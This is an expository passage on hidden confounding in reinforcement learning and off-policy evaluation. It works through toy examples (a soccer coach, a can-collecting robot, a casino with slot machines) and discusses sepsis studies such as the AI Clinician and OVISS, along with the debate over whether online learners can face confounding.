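In 2003 work on dynamic treatment regimes, Murphy studied how to find the best rule. The recursion is the same, except that it takes the maximum over actions instead of the average over the policy's choices. Alvarez and Ferrando note that Murphy developed the equivalent of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, without using the name. Murphy used the term "optimal benefit-to-go" for what a reinforcement learning researcher would call the optimal value.

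In the example above, the best policy is to treat everyone at both steps. But suppose treatment at step 2 has side effects as bad as losing 0.15 of a success. For an ill patient, treatment at step 2 is then worth 0.35 and no treatment is worth 0.30. For a well patient, treatment is worth 0.75 and no treatment is worth 0.80. The best choice at step 2 is therefore to treat only the ill. Given that choice, treatment at step 1 is worth 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.62, and no treatment is worth 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.44. The best policy is now to treat everyone at step 1 and only the ill at step 2.

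Real patients have too many characteristics for a table, so analysts use regressions. In the two-step procedure Rawat describes, the analyst regresses the outcome on the history and the action at step 2, finds each patient's highest predicted outcome, and uses it as the outcome in a regression for step 1. Reinforcement learning researchers call this procedure fitted Q-iteration. *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* (2026) evaluates fixed sequences of treatments with a similar chain of regressions and compares it to temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects each estimate of value using a later one.

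### Sequential ignorability

The recursion itself is only arithmetic on observed frequencies. It gives the effect of a policy if the data meet a condition called sequential ignorability. Namkoong and colleagues define it as follows: at each step, given the history so far, the action is independent of all the potential states and rewards that could follow. In the example, write Y(a₁, a₂) for the outcome a patient would have under actions a₁ and a₂, L(a₁) for the state the patient would be in at step 2 after a₁, and ⫫ for "is independent of". The condition then has two parts:

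{Y(a₁, a₂), L(a₁)} ⫫ A₁

Y(a₁, a₂) ⫫ A₂ | A₁ = a₁, L = l

The coin toss guarantees the first line. The second holds if the doctors' choices depended only on illness, earlier treatment and chance. It can fail if they also used information missing from the record.

According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins thought about the condition by viewing the data as five randomized trials. One takes place at step 1 and four at step 2, one for each combination of earlier treatment and current state. The four trials at step 2 correspond to the rows of the table. The chance of treatment may differ between rows, as long as treatment is random within each row.

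Dawid and Didelez point out that the condition links what happened under the behaviour policy to what would happen under another policy, so no amount of data from the behaviour policy alone can establish it. We also need to know how the doctors made their choices.

Overlap must also hold at every step, in every history that the policy being evaluated can reach. Finding the best policy requires data on every action being compared.

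Papers on reinforcement learning often assume sequential ignorability without stating it. Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, attribute this to the field's usual test cases. In chess or simulated driving, the behaviour policy responds only to the state the environment supplies, so the data resemble those from an experiment that randomizes actions within each state. A doctor, however, may respond to a patient's concerns without writing them down, so the recorded state can omit a confounder.

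### What the Markov assumption adds

Sequential ignorability concerns how the behaviour policy chose its actions. The Markov assumption concerns how the environment responds to them: the state must contain everything about the past that matters for what follows. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) it reads:

P(S_{t+1}, R_t | history, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_t | S_t, A_t)

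Neither the Markov assumption nor ignorability implies the other. Researchers who study dynamic treatment regimes usually define the state as the whole history, so the Markov assumption holds automatically and they can concentrate on ignorability.

A learner needs much less data under the Markov assumption. With two possible conditions and two actions per step, there are 524,288 possible histories by the tenth decision, and most would never occur in a realistic dataset. Under the Markov assumption, the learner has only two states to distinguish. If the environment also behaves the same way at every step, an assumption called time-invariance, the learner can pool data from all the steps. Andersen and Zhao note that time-invariance does not affect whether a policy's effect can, in principle, be determined from the data.

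If the Markov assumption is false, the recursion can go wrong even when sequential ignorability holds. The Markov assumption holds in the first version of the example, because success depends only on illness and treatment at step 2, but it fails in the version with strong and weak constitutions, because the earlier treatment helps to predict who is strong. A learner that took illness to be the whole state would combine the patients who had and had not received treatment at step 1, and find success rates of 50% for the ill and 75% for the well. The recursion would then give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65 for treating at step 1 and 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55 for not treating. The treatment at step 1 would appear to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, although it has no effect on success. Including the earlier treatment in the state corrects the error.

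Andersen and Zhao simulated a shipping company that sets container prices every week, and had a standard algorithm learn a new pricing policy from the results of the old one. In one scenario, customers compared the latest price with the previous one, and the staff took this into account. The learned policy earned 9% to 15% less than the staff's pricing when the state omitted the relevant previous price, and 10% to 62% more when the state included it. In another scenario, a lasting market trend violated the Markov assumption. The learned policy still earned about 4% more than the staff's when the trend was weak or moderate, but hardly any more when it was strong. The sizes of these effects depend on how the researchers built the simulation.

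Adding variables to the state can also cause confounding. In a simpler scenario from the same paper, port congestion affects both the price and the ships' capacity, while the market trend affects both capacity and bookings. Nobody records congestion or the trend. Including capacity in the state links congestion to the trend, much as the "unusual day" label linked hurry and parties, and so confounds the effect of price on bookings. The correct state here includes the previous price but not capacity.

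## Hidden confounders: when the data come from someone who saw more

Sequential ignorability fails when the behaviour policy used information that is missing from the record and affects the rewards or later states. This is hidden confounding, which *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) calls unmeasured confounding.

Schulte and Poupart adapt an example from Zhang and colleagues in which a drone films traffic from above and records the position of every car, but not the tail lights. Drivers brake when the tail lights ahead come on, which is also when a collision is most likely. An agent that learns from the drone's data sees that braking and collisions tend to occur together and may conclude that braking is dangerous.

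Namkoong and colleagues argue that such gaps are almost unavoidable when nobody knows exactly how the behaviour policy worked. The gaps arise with automated decisions as well as human ones, since automated systems at technology companies sometimes use features that nobody logs.

### The confounded Markov decision process

The usual model of this situation is the confounded Markov decision process, which Schulte and Poupart credit to a 2016 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim. It divides the state into a recorded part o and a hidden part z. In the version by Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, each step works as follows:

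1. The behaviour policy μ responds to both parts of the state and picks action a with probability μ(a | o, z).
2. The environment produces a reward and a next state, both of which depend on o, z and a.
3. The record keeps o, a and the reward, but not z.

The learner needs a policy π(a | o) that works without z. In the causal graph of the data, z has arrows to the action, the reward and the next state. The learner's policy removes the arrow from z to the action. The hidden part z may change from step to step or stay fixed. Lu and colleagues assume that it stays fixed throughout an episode, as a patient's socio-economic status would. That status can affect both the patient's general health and the medication they have access to.

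Write r(o, z, a) for the expected reward. For a single decision, the average reward in the log and the average reward under an imposed action are:

E[R | o, a] = Σ_z r(o, z, a) P(z | o, a)

E[R | o, do(a)] = Σ_z r(o, z, a) P(z | o)

As in the kidney stone example, the two averages differ only in their weights. By Bayes' rule, P(z | o, a) equals P(z | o) multiplied by μ(a | o, z) / μ(a | o), where μ(a | o) is how often the behaviour policy takes a when the recorded part is o. The average from the log therefore gives extra weight to the hidden conditions in which the behaviour policy took a more often than its average for o. The two averages agree if the behaviour policy does not depend on z, because the ratio is then 1, or if the reward does not depend on z.

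With several decisions, the same error affects the predicted next state, and errors can build up. Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at every decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if hidden information makes each of 20 importance weights 10% too large, their product is 6.7 times too large.

### The coach and the missing quarter

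In Schulte and Poupart's example, a soccer player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the shot scores if the goalie is unhealthy. Suppose a coach records the player's position, shots and goals, but has no health data.

In 800 moments of play, the player is close to the goal in 400 and healthy in 200 of those 400. The player shoots in these 200 moments and scores 100 times, so the coach estimates that a shot from close range has a 1/2 chance of scoring. If the coach ordered a shot in all 400 close moments, this estimate would predict 200 goals. The player would still score only 100, a rate of 1/4, because the 200 added shots, taken when the player isn't healthy, would all miss.

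The missing 100 goals, a quarter of 400, are the ones the coach expected from the 200 moments when the player was close but unhealthy. The log contains no shots from those moments. Among recorded close shots, the player is healthy every time, whereas among all close moments the player is healthy half the time:

- Recorded shots: 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 0 = 1/2
- Ordered shots: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4

An error of this size can lead to a bad decision. Suppose that passing from close range leads to a goal one time in three, whatever the player's health. If the player chooses when to shoot and when to pass, 42% of close moments produce a goal. The coach expects to raise this to 50% by ordering a shot every time, but the order lowers it to 25%. Without health data, ordering a pass every time would be better than ordering a shot every time, because it gives 33%.

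The coach cannot detect this bias from the log alone. Suppose health affected whether the player shoots but not whether a shot scores, perhaps because the player is cautious about an injury that doesn't weaken the kick. The player would still shoot in 200 of the 400 close moments and score 100 times, so the log would be exactly the same. But ordered shots would also score half the time, so there would be no bias. Health would be a hidden cause of the action, but not a confounder. To tell the two situations apart, the coach needs knowledge about injuries and kicking that is not in the data.

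### Partial observability, distribution shift and noise

Small changes to the example show how hidden confounding differs from several other problems that can make a learner's estimates or policies worse. All the rates are for shots from close range.

| Version of the example | Scoring rate in the log | Scoring rate of ordered shots |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounding: the player responds to health, and the coach has no health data | 1/2 | 1/4 |
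| Harmless hidden cause: health affects shooting but not scoring | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Partial observability: the player ignores health too and tosses a coin when close | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Distribution shift: the coach has health data, but next season's goalies are unhealthy only one time in ten | 1/2 for a healthy player | 1/10 for a healthy player |
| Noise: the player tosses a coin, and the log has only 16 close shots | 1/4, give or take 0.11 | 1/4 |

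Partial observability limits what a policy can do. The coach cannot order "shoot only if healthy" without knowing the player's health, so even the coach's best policy may be worse than the player's. But if the player did not use health information either, the coach can still use the log to correctly estimate the value of every order the coach can give. Hidden confounding arises only when the behaviour policy used information that the learner lacks.

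With distribution shift, the estimate is correct for the environment that produced the data but wrong for the new one. Researchers in offline learning also use the term for poor overlap. More seasons of play can eventually fix poor overlap if the coach has health data and the player sometimes shoots while unhealthy.

The typical error from noise also shrinks with more data, from 0.11 with 16 shots to 0.011 with 1,600. The bias from hidden confounding doesn't shrink, so more data only makes the coach more certain of a wrong estimate.

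### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a reinforcement learning agent that recommends doses of both.

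The agent learned its policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. For each four-hour step, an algorithm used 48 variables to assign the patient's condition to one of 750 states. The agent chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and received a final reward of 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. On 79,073 admissions at other hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the agent's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The agent recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

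Each of the 750 states may include patients who looked very different to their doctors. Namkoong and colleagues point out that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so other illnesses that complicate sepsis often go unrecorded. If doctors give more treatment to patients who look sicker than others in the same state, the treatment will appear more harmful than it is.

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this came from the evaluation method, weighted importance sampling. This method divides by the sum of the importance weights, and when used to evaluate a no-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which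 leaves the healthiest. Komorowski and colleagues argued that the same bias could not explain the agent's policy, because the agent would then mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

This is a good answer for vasopressors. If sicker patients got more of them for unrecorded reasons, the bias would work against the agent's recommendation to use more. But the agent also recommended less fluid, and the same bias could produce that result. The high score of the no-drug policy is also a warning sign. Weighting did not correct for the good health of the untreated group, so either too few seriously ill patients went untreated, or the untreated patients were healthier than the 750 states could show.

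Komorowski and colleagues also tested their model of the environment by running it with the doctors' policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This shows that the model fits the data, but a confounded model can pass the same test. The coach's model also correctly predicts how often the player scores when the player decides whether to shoot, and goes wrong only when someone else decides. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is evidence of overlap, but overlap does not rule out hidden confounding.

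The 2018 study did deal directly with one hidden confounder, the doctors' judgment that treatment is futile. Doctors who reach this judgment may withdraw treatment, and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. An agent could learn that stopping vasopressors kills patients, or, as Liao and colleagues warn, a learned policy could copy the withdrawals. The study therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of data collection and died within the next 24 hours. However, this rule removes only patients who died, so it may introduce bias.

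Researchers can't measure the remaining bias from real records, but they can in a simulator, where they can run any policy and see what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such an experiment by Oberst and Sontag. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learner, and evaluating the learned policy from recorded data made it look better than it was. The simulator was simple, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how serious it is in hospitals.

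In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready for use on patients, and needed prospective testing.

### Vasopressin timing: the OVISS study

Later studies have tested for hidden confounding more openly. A prominent example is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). In septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin. No randomized trial has established the best time to add it.

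The agent learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, it chose whether to start vasopressin. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical review from May 2025, lists the rewards as −20 for death, +1 for each hour of survival, and +1 to +3 for improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measures. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the learned rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

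| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

They estimated the effect on mortality by comparing hours when the doctors' action matched the rule with hours when it did not. They used inverse probability weights to adjust for recorded confounders that change over time. The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

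The adjustment covers only what the records contain, and they lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, also list antibiotics and bacterial culture results as missing. The Bottom Line adds bedside information, such as heart ultrasound and how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure.

Some of these gaps could make the rule look better than it is. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring, and they list this as one way the rule might improve outcomes. But if teams that monitor patients more closely both start vasopressin earlier and save more patients by other means, close monitoring is a hidden confounder. A hospital that gave vasopressin earlier without monitoring patients more closely would not get the part of the benefit that came from those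 other means.

To measure how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, the study reports an E-value of 1.46. The standard formula for a common outcome such as death in these patients first takes the square root of the odds ratio to approximate a ratio of risks, here √0.81 = 0.90. It then inverts any ratio below 1, which gives RR = 1.11, and calculates:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

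A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole result if it were associated with both following the rule and survival by a factor of 1.46 each, beyond what the recorded variables account for. Applying the formula to the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, shows that associations of 1.27 could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Murray and colleagues conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences could influence the results. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly be such a difference.

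When Kalimouttou and colleagues also added characteristics of the hospitals and intensive-care units to the analysis, the odds ratio for the largest group of patients was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. They call this consistent with the main result, though the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

They ran two falsification tests, which look for an association where there should be none. In the first, they checked whether matching the learned rule was associated with dying in an odd rather than an even hour, and found no significant association. This test can detect some faults in the analysis, but not the most worrying kind of confounding, because neither attentive care nor severe illness should make odd-hour deaths more likely than even-hour ones. In the second, they replaced the learned rule with "start vasopressin two hours after shock begins" and found no significant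 association with mortality. That result is harder to interpret, since starting at two hours might really help or harm some patients.

The result also depended on design choices, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the rewards differently. The doctors' timing rarely matched the rule's. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin at some point and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the rule recommended. The Bottom Line warns that, with so few matches, a small number of cases can carry large weights and make the estimates unstable.

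Murray and colleagues call for caution because the OVISS benefit is larger than earlier evidence would suggest. They cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a risk of death 0.95 times that of the comparison group, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. These trials tested whether to give the drug, not the learned rule for when to start it, so they do not contradict OVISS, but they do make a large benefit less likely. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a May 2026 review, still describes the best timing as uncertain.

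Another approach is to judge treatment decisions without patient outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores physicians' choices in sepsis cases by experts' ratings of each possible treatment. Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients do not directly affect these scores, but the scores are only as accurate as the experts' beliefs about what works.

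A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho uses randomization to study when to add vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, each hospital alternates between two strategies: adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. A patient's assigned strategy depends on the hospital and the date, not on anything a doctor notices at the bedside. Doctors may still depart from the strategy for individual patients, perhaps for reasons they don't record. Comparing patients by assigned strategy, rather than by the treatment they received, keeps those reasons from confounding the result.

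## Does an agent that learns from its own actions face confounding?

The organisers of the vasopressin trial know what determines each patient's assigned strategy because they set the schedule. Similarly, an agent that learns online picks its own actions, so it should have access to whatever it based them on. Schulte and Poupart conclude that online learning is free of hidden confounding, and that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate causal effects when they learn this way. The argument works if the learner records everything its policy responded to. Some common ways of training agents break that condition, and in a well-known example about slot machines, the agent doesn't know why it makes its own choices.

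### The argument in three steps

1. An online learner observes everything that its behaviour policy observes, because it carries out that policy itself.
2. It therefore observes every common cause of its actions and its rewards.
3. Conditional and interventional probabilities then agree: P(r | o, a) = P(r | o, do(a)), where r is the reward and o is what the learner observes.

Many agents explore by following their current policy most of the time and picking a random action otherwise. This exploring policy differs from the one the agent is trying to improve, but both take the same observations as input. Agents also often train on a replay buffer, which stores experience from their earlier policies, and those policies took the same observations as input too.

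The second step follows because the inputs to a policy are the direct causes of its actions. If the policy also uses a random number generator, the random number is not a confounder, just as the soccer player's coin toss was not. Much of the environment can still be hidden from the agent, but the hidden parts can affect its decisions only through what it observes.

The third step uses the lemma about adjusting for all the direct causes of an action. The lemma applies to the next state as well as the reward. The Bellman equation combines the two into action values, so action values also describe the effects of interventions. The agent doesn't need a causal graph. It needs only the information that the reward came after the action and so cannot have caused it.

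Schulte and Poupart list two ways to meet the condition besides online learning: evaluating the same policy that produced the data, and full observability. Their example of full observability is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose training began with records of games by human masters. Nothing on a Go board is hidden, so the program had the same view of the game as the players.

But the board doesn't show how strong the players are, and strong players both choose better moves now and play better later. A program that used the records to estimate which moves lead to wins could credit a move for wins that came from the skill of the players who chose it. Full observability has to cover everything that affects the outcome, including how the rest of the game is played.

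In *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Briglia says reinforcement learning has done well under the same three conditions. Briglia expects confounding to make policies brittle outside those conditions, especially when several agents act at once.

### Overrides and faulty motors

Suppose the can robot learns online while a caretaker watches and can stop it. The floor is wet one time in five, which the caretaker can see and the robot cannot. A search collects two cans on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the robot slips and receives a reward of −3. The robot decides to search 100 times, and the caretaker stops it on the 20 occasions when the floor is wet. A stopped robot earns nothing. With these invented numbers, "the value of searching" could mean three different things:

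| What is being evaluated | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Searches that the robot carried out | 160/80 = 2.0 |
| Decisions to search, with the caretaker watching | 160/100 = 1.6 |
| Decisions to search, with nobody watching | (160 − 60)/100 = 1.0 |

The first figure is misleading because of hidden confounding. The wet floor affects both whether a search goes ahead and how it would turn out, but the robot has no record of it. The robot and the caretaker together determine the behaviour policy, which the robot could not carry out alone. A learner that credits rewards to the movements that took place can therefore face hidden confounding even though it acts online.

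If the learner credits rewards to its own decisions instead, Schulte and Poupart's argument holds. Only the robot's observations influenced those decisions, so 1.6 is a correct estimate of what a decision to search achieves, but only while the caretaker is there. The robot can't learn the unsupervised value of 1.0 from this log, which contains no searches on wet floors.

Faulty motors raise the same question about what counts as the action. Suppose a motor tends to stall when the battery is weak, and a weak battery also makes searches less productive. If the robot has no battery gauge, a comparison of completed movements is confounded, but a comparison of commands is not. A program has easy access to its own commands, so this case mostly supports Schulte and Poupart's view. The estimates of the commands' effects become outdated if someone repairs the motor, because the same command then has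 a different effect.

### Gaps in the agent's own records

Schulte and Poupart treat the agent's memory as one of the inputs to its policy. They represent this memory as a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden parts of the environment. The agent updates this distribution after each observation. Their proof assumes that the learner takes this memory into account, but a replay buffer may not contain it.

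Suppose the can robot has no battery gauge but remembers how long ago it recharged. In 100 decisions soon after recharging, it searches 90 times and earns an average reward of 2 per search. In 100 decisions long after recharging, it searches only 20 times and earns an average of 1 per search, because the battery is often low. The buffer stores the camera image, the action and the reward, and the image looks the same in both situations. The average reward for a search in the buffer is (180 + 20)/110 = 1.82, but searching at a randomly chosen moment among the 200 would earn 1.5 on average. If waiting always earned 1.6, a program trained on this buffer would wrongly prefer searching.

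The robot's own memory is a hidden confounder here, because the robot had it when it acted but the program that later learns from the buffer doesn't. Storing the memory, or the full history of observations and actions, in the buffer solves the problem. So the first step of the argument is true of the learner only if "what the learner observes" means the data it trains on.

Changes over time can cause a similar problem. Suppose an early version of the policy searched in 80 of 100 decisions, when the office was busy and each search found three cans. A later version searched in 20 of 100 decisions, when each search found one. The searches in the buffer found an average of 2.6 cans, but searches at random times over the whole period would have found an average of 2. The date is a common cause of the action and the reward, because it determined both which policy was in use and how many cans there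 were. Schulte and Poupart's model rules this out by assuming time-invariance.

### A teacher with privileged inputs

Engineers sometimes train a robot in simulation with the help of a teacher, a program that receives information the finished robot will not have, such as the exact friction of the floor. If the teacher chooses the actions and the robot learns from the results, the friction can confound the data by affecting both the teacher's choices and the results. This can happen even when the robot learns while the simulator is running. If the robot chooses the actions from its own observations and the teacher only comments on them, the teacher's extra information does not influence the actions and so does not confound the data in this way.

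Schulte and Poupart accept this case as an exception, which they call "asymmetric imitation learning". It is also a good reason to prefer the 2025 version of their argument, where the criterion is whether the learner could carry out the behaviour policy itself. That criterion gives the right answer for the teacher, the caretaker and the incomplete buffer, while the criterion of whether learning is "online" does not.

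### The greedy casino

The hardest case for the argument is an agent that acts alone and keeps complete records of what it knows, but doesn't know what causes its choices. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes such an agent in a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between options with unknown payouts.

In their example, a casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has discovered that whether a gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking together predict which machine the gambler will play. Sober gamblers choose M1 if the lights are not blinking and M2 if they are. Drunk gamblers do the opposite. Half of the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half of the time, and the two are independent. The gamblers are unaware of this pattern.

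The machines can detect whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino sets their payout rates accordingly. The table gives the probability of winning, with the gambler's natural choice in bold:

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **0.10** | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| M2 | 0.50 | **0.10** | **0.20** | 0.40 |

All four columns are equally likely, so the average chances of winning are:

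- Following one's inclination: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15
- Playing M1 every time: (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30
- Playing M2 every time: (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40)/4 = 0.30
- Playing against one's inclination: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45

In this example, the law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors test the machines by assigning gamblers to them at random, find a rate of exactly 30% on each, and let the casino keep operating. But gamblers who choose their own machines win only 15% of the time.

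A standard bandit algorithm does no better than the inspectors, because it chooses a machine without regard to the gambler's inclination. It correctly estimates that both machines pay out 30% of the time, so more data will not help. A gambler who always plays the machine he is not inclined to play wins 45% of the time. Even someone who knew the state of the lights and the gambler's condition could not do better, because that machine has the higher payout rate in every column.

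Switching works because the gambler's inclination is evidence about the hidden conditions. A gambler about to play M1 is either sober with the lights steady or drunk with the lights blinking. The gambler doesn't need to know which, because M2 pays more in both cases.

### A rule that conditions on the intended action

The usual rule for a bandit is to choose the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)], where Y is the payout. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose choosing the action with the highest

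E[Y_a | X = x′]

where x′ is the action the agent is about to take. The expression stands for the expected payout of action a among cases in which the agent intends x′. It is a counterfactual quantity when a and x′ differ, because it combines what the agent would naturally have done with the result of doing something else. Statisticians know it from the "effect of the treatment on the treated", which compares outcomes with and without a treatment among the people who actually received it.

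For a gambler who intends to play M1, the expected payout is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15 from M1 and (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45 from M2. For one who intends to play M2, it is 0.45 from M1 and 0.15 from M2. A gambler who follows the rule therefore switches machines in either case.

In practice nobody outside the casino has the payout table, so these figures have to come from data. The payout for following one's inclination is easy to find, because watching gamblers play freely gives 0.15. With only two machines, simple algebra gives the other figure. Half of the gamblers intend to play M1 and half intend to play M2, so the inspectors' result for M2 is an average over both groups:

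0.30 = 0.5 × E[Y_M2 | X = M1] + 0.5 × 0.15

The unknown term is therefore 0.45. Together, the inspectors' data and the observations of free play show that switching is better, though neither is enough alone. This method fails with three machines because each such equation then has two unknown terms.

A more general method is intention-specific randomization. The experimenter interrupts each gambler just before they play, records which machine they were about to choose, and then assigns a machine at random. Grouping the results by intended machine gives all the payouts the rule needs, for any number of machines.

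Schulte and Poupart's lemma explains why this works. Once the experimenter takes over, the gambler's hidden condition no longer influences which machine the gambler plays. If an algorithm later chooses the machine based on the recorded intention, only that intention, chance and the algorithm's past data affect the choice. In either case, P(y | x′, a) equals P(y | x′, do(a)).

### The simulations

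Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the rule with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. It keeps a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest draw. They compared three versions:

- The standard version ignores the gambler's intention.
- The contextual version keeps separate estimates for each intended machine.
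- The causal version also starts with the payout rates of gamblers who play freely. In addition, it scales down the draws for whichever machine currently looks worse, so that it settles on the better one sooner.

Each simulation had 1,000 plays, and the results are averages over 1,000 repetitions. The measure is regret, the expected payout lost compared with always choosing the best machine for the gambler's actual condition and the state of the lights.

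| Version | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in a second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Contextual | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal | 0.9 | 4.7 |

In the second casino, M1 looks better when gamblers play freely (0.40 against 0.15), but M2 looks slightly better when inspectors assign the machines at random (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy is again to switch every time, which pays 0.45.

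The standard version's regret is close to what the payout rates imply. In the greedy casino, the standard version earns 0.30 per play when 0.45 is possible, a loss of 150 over 1,000 plays. Most of the improvement comes from recording the intention. The contextual version removes about 93% as much regret as the causal version in the first casino, and about 89% as much in the second.

### The reviewers' objection

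One reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, whose review NIPS published with the paper, argues that if the intention can be measured before the gambler plays, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit with the intention as the context. The reviewer also asks why only the causal version had the data on free play, since the contextual version might have done at least as well with the same data.

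Another reviewer suggests an even simpler solution. Instead of M1 and M2, the two options could be "follow the intuition" and "go against it", and any standard algorithm would quickly learn to choose the second. This reviewer also asks what happens when the intention is unrelated to the payouts, and points out that in a real casino a learner could look at the lights.

In their reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agree that a contextual bandit algorithm can solve the problem if it treats the intention as context, which they call "the essence of what we are proposing". They claim three contributions: separating the intended action from the executed one, using this distinction to make proper use of observational data, and showing that the combination improves Thompson sampling. They add that with two actions their approach doesn't need a record of intentions, because the algebra above uses only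 the actions people took.

The reviewers are right that once the intention is in the data, a contextual bandit algorithm needs no causal theory to learn that switching earns more reward. The published comparison also still has the flaw that the first reviewer pointed out. The causal version had both extra data and an extra weighting rule, so the difference between 11.0 and 0.9 doesn't show that it would beat a contextual algorithm with the same advantages.

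The causal analysis is more useful for deciding what to record. The designer of a standard algorithm would see two machines with the same payout rate and have no reason to look further. The payout rate is 0.15 in free play and 0.30 under random assignment, which shows that a hidden factor influences both choices and payouts, so intentions are worth recording. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also note in the published paper that not every variable is a suitable context, and that recognising a suitable one requires understanding how the data arose. The "unusual day" label in the can robot's log, for example, is unsuitable.

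Bareinboim and colleagues return to the objection in their 2026 introduction. They reply first that an intention differs from an ordinary context because it is itself an action, the one that would have taken place if nobody had intervened. They also reply that standard online algorithms discard the intention, and that obtaining it requires a different kind of interaction with the environment. Both replies are true, but they concern where the context comes from. The algorithm they propose there runs a separate copy of a standard bandit algorithm for each intended action, which is one way to solve a contextual bandit problem.

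### Can a program's choices have causes hidden from it?

A gambler may not know why M1 seems appealing, but Schulte and Poupart doubt that the causes of a computer program's choices would be hidden from it in the same way. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, and therefore the possible causes of its outputs. A learner with access to the program that chooses its actions also has access to those inputs.

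The two sides agree on the mathematics. Schulte and Poupart prove that if the learner observes all the common causes of its actions and rewards, then the action it was going to take carries no further information about what another action would achieve:

P(y | o, X = x′, do(a)) = P(y | o, do(a))

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that knowing an agent's intended action has no value when there is no hidden confounding. In a program with complete records, the intended action is a function of the program's inputs and perhaps a random number, so anyone who has the inputs learns nothing more about the environment from the intention. The disagreement is therefore about whether real agents' choices have hidden causes.

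Whether the casino is a counterexample depends on who chooses the machine. If a bandit algorithm chooses, its estimate of 0.30 for each machine is correct, so the data it collects has no hidden confounding. But an agent can estimate each action's effect correctly and still be unaware of a much better policy. In the casino, this happens because the algorithm doesn't observe the gambler's inclination, which it could have used.

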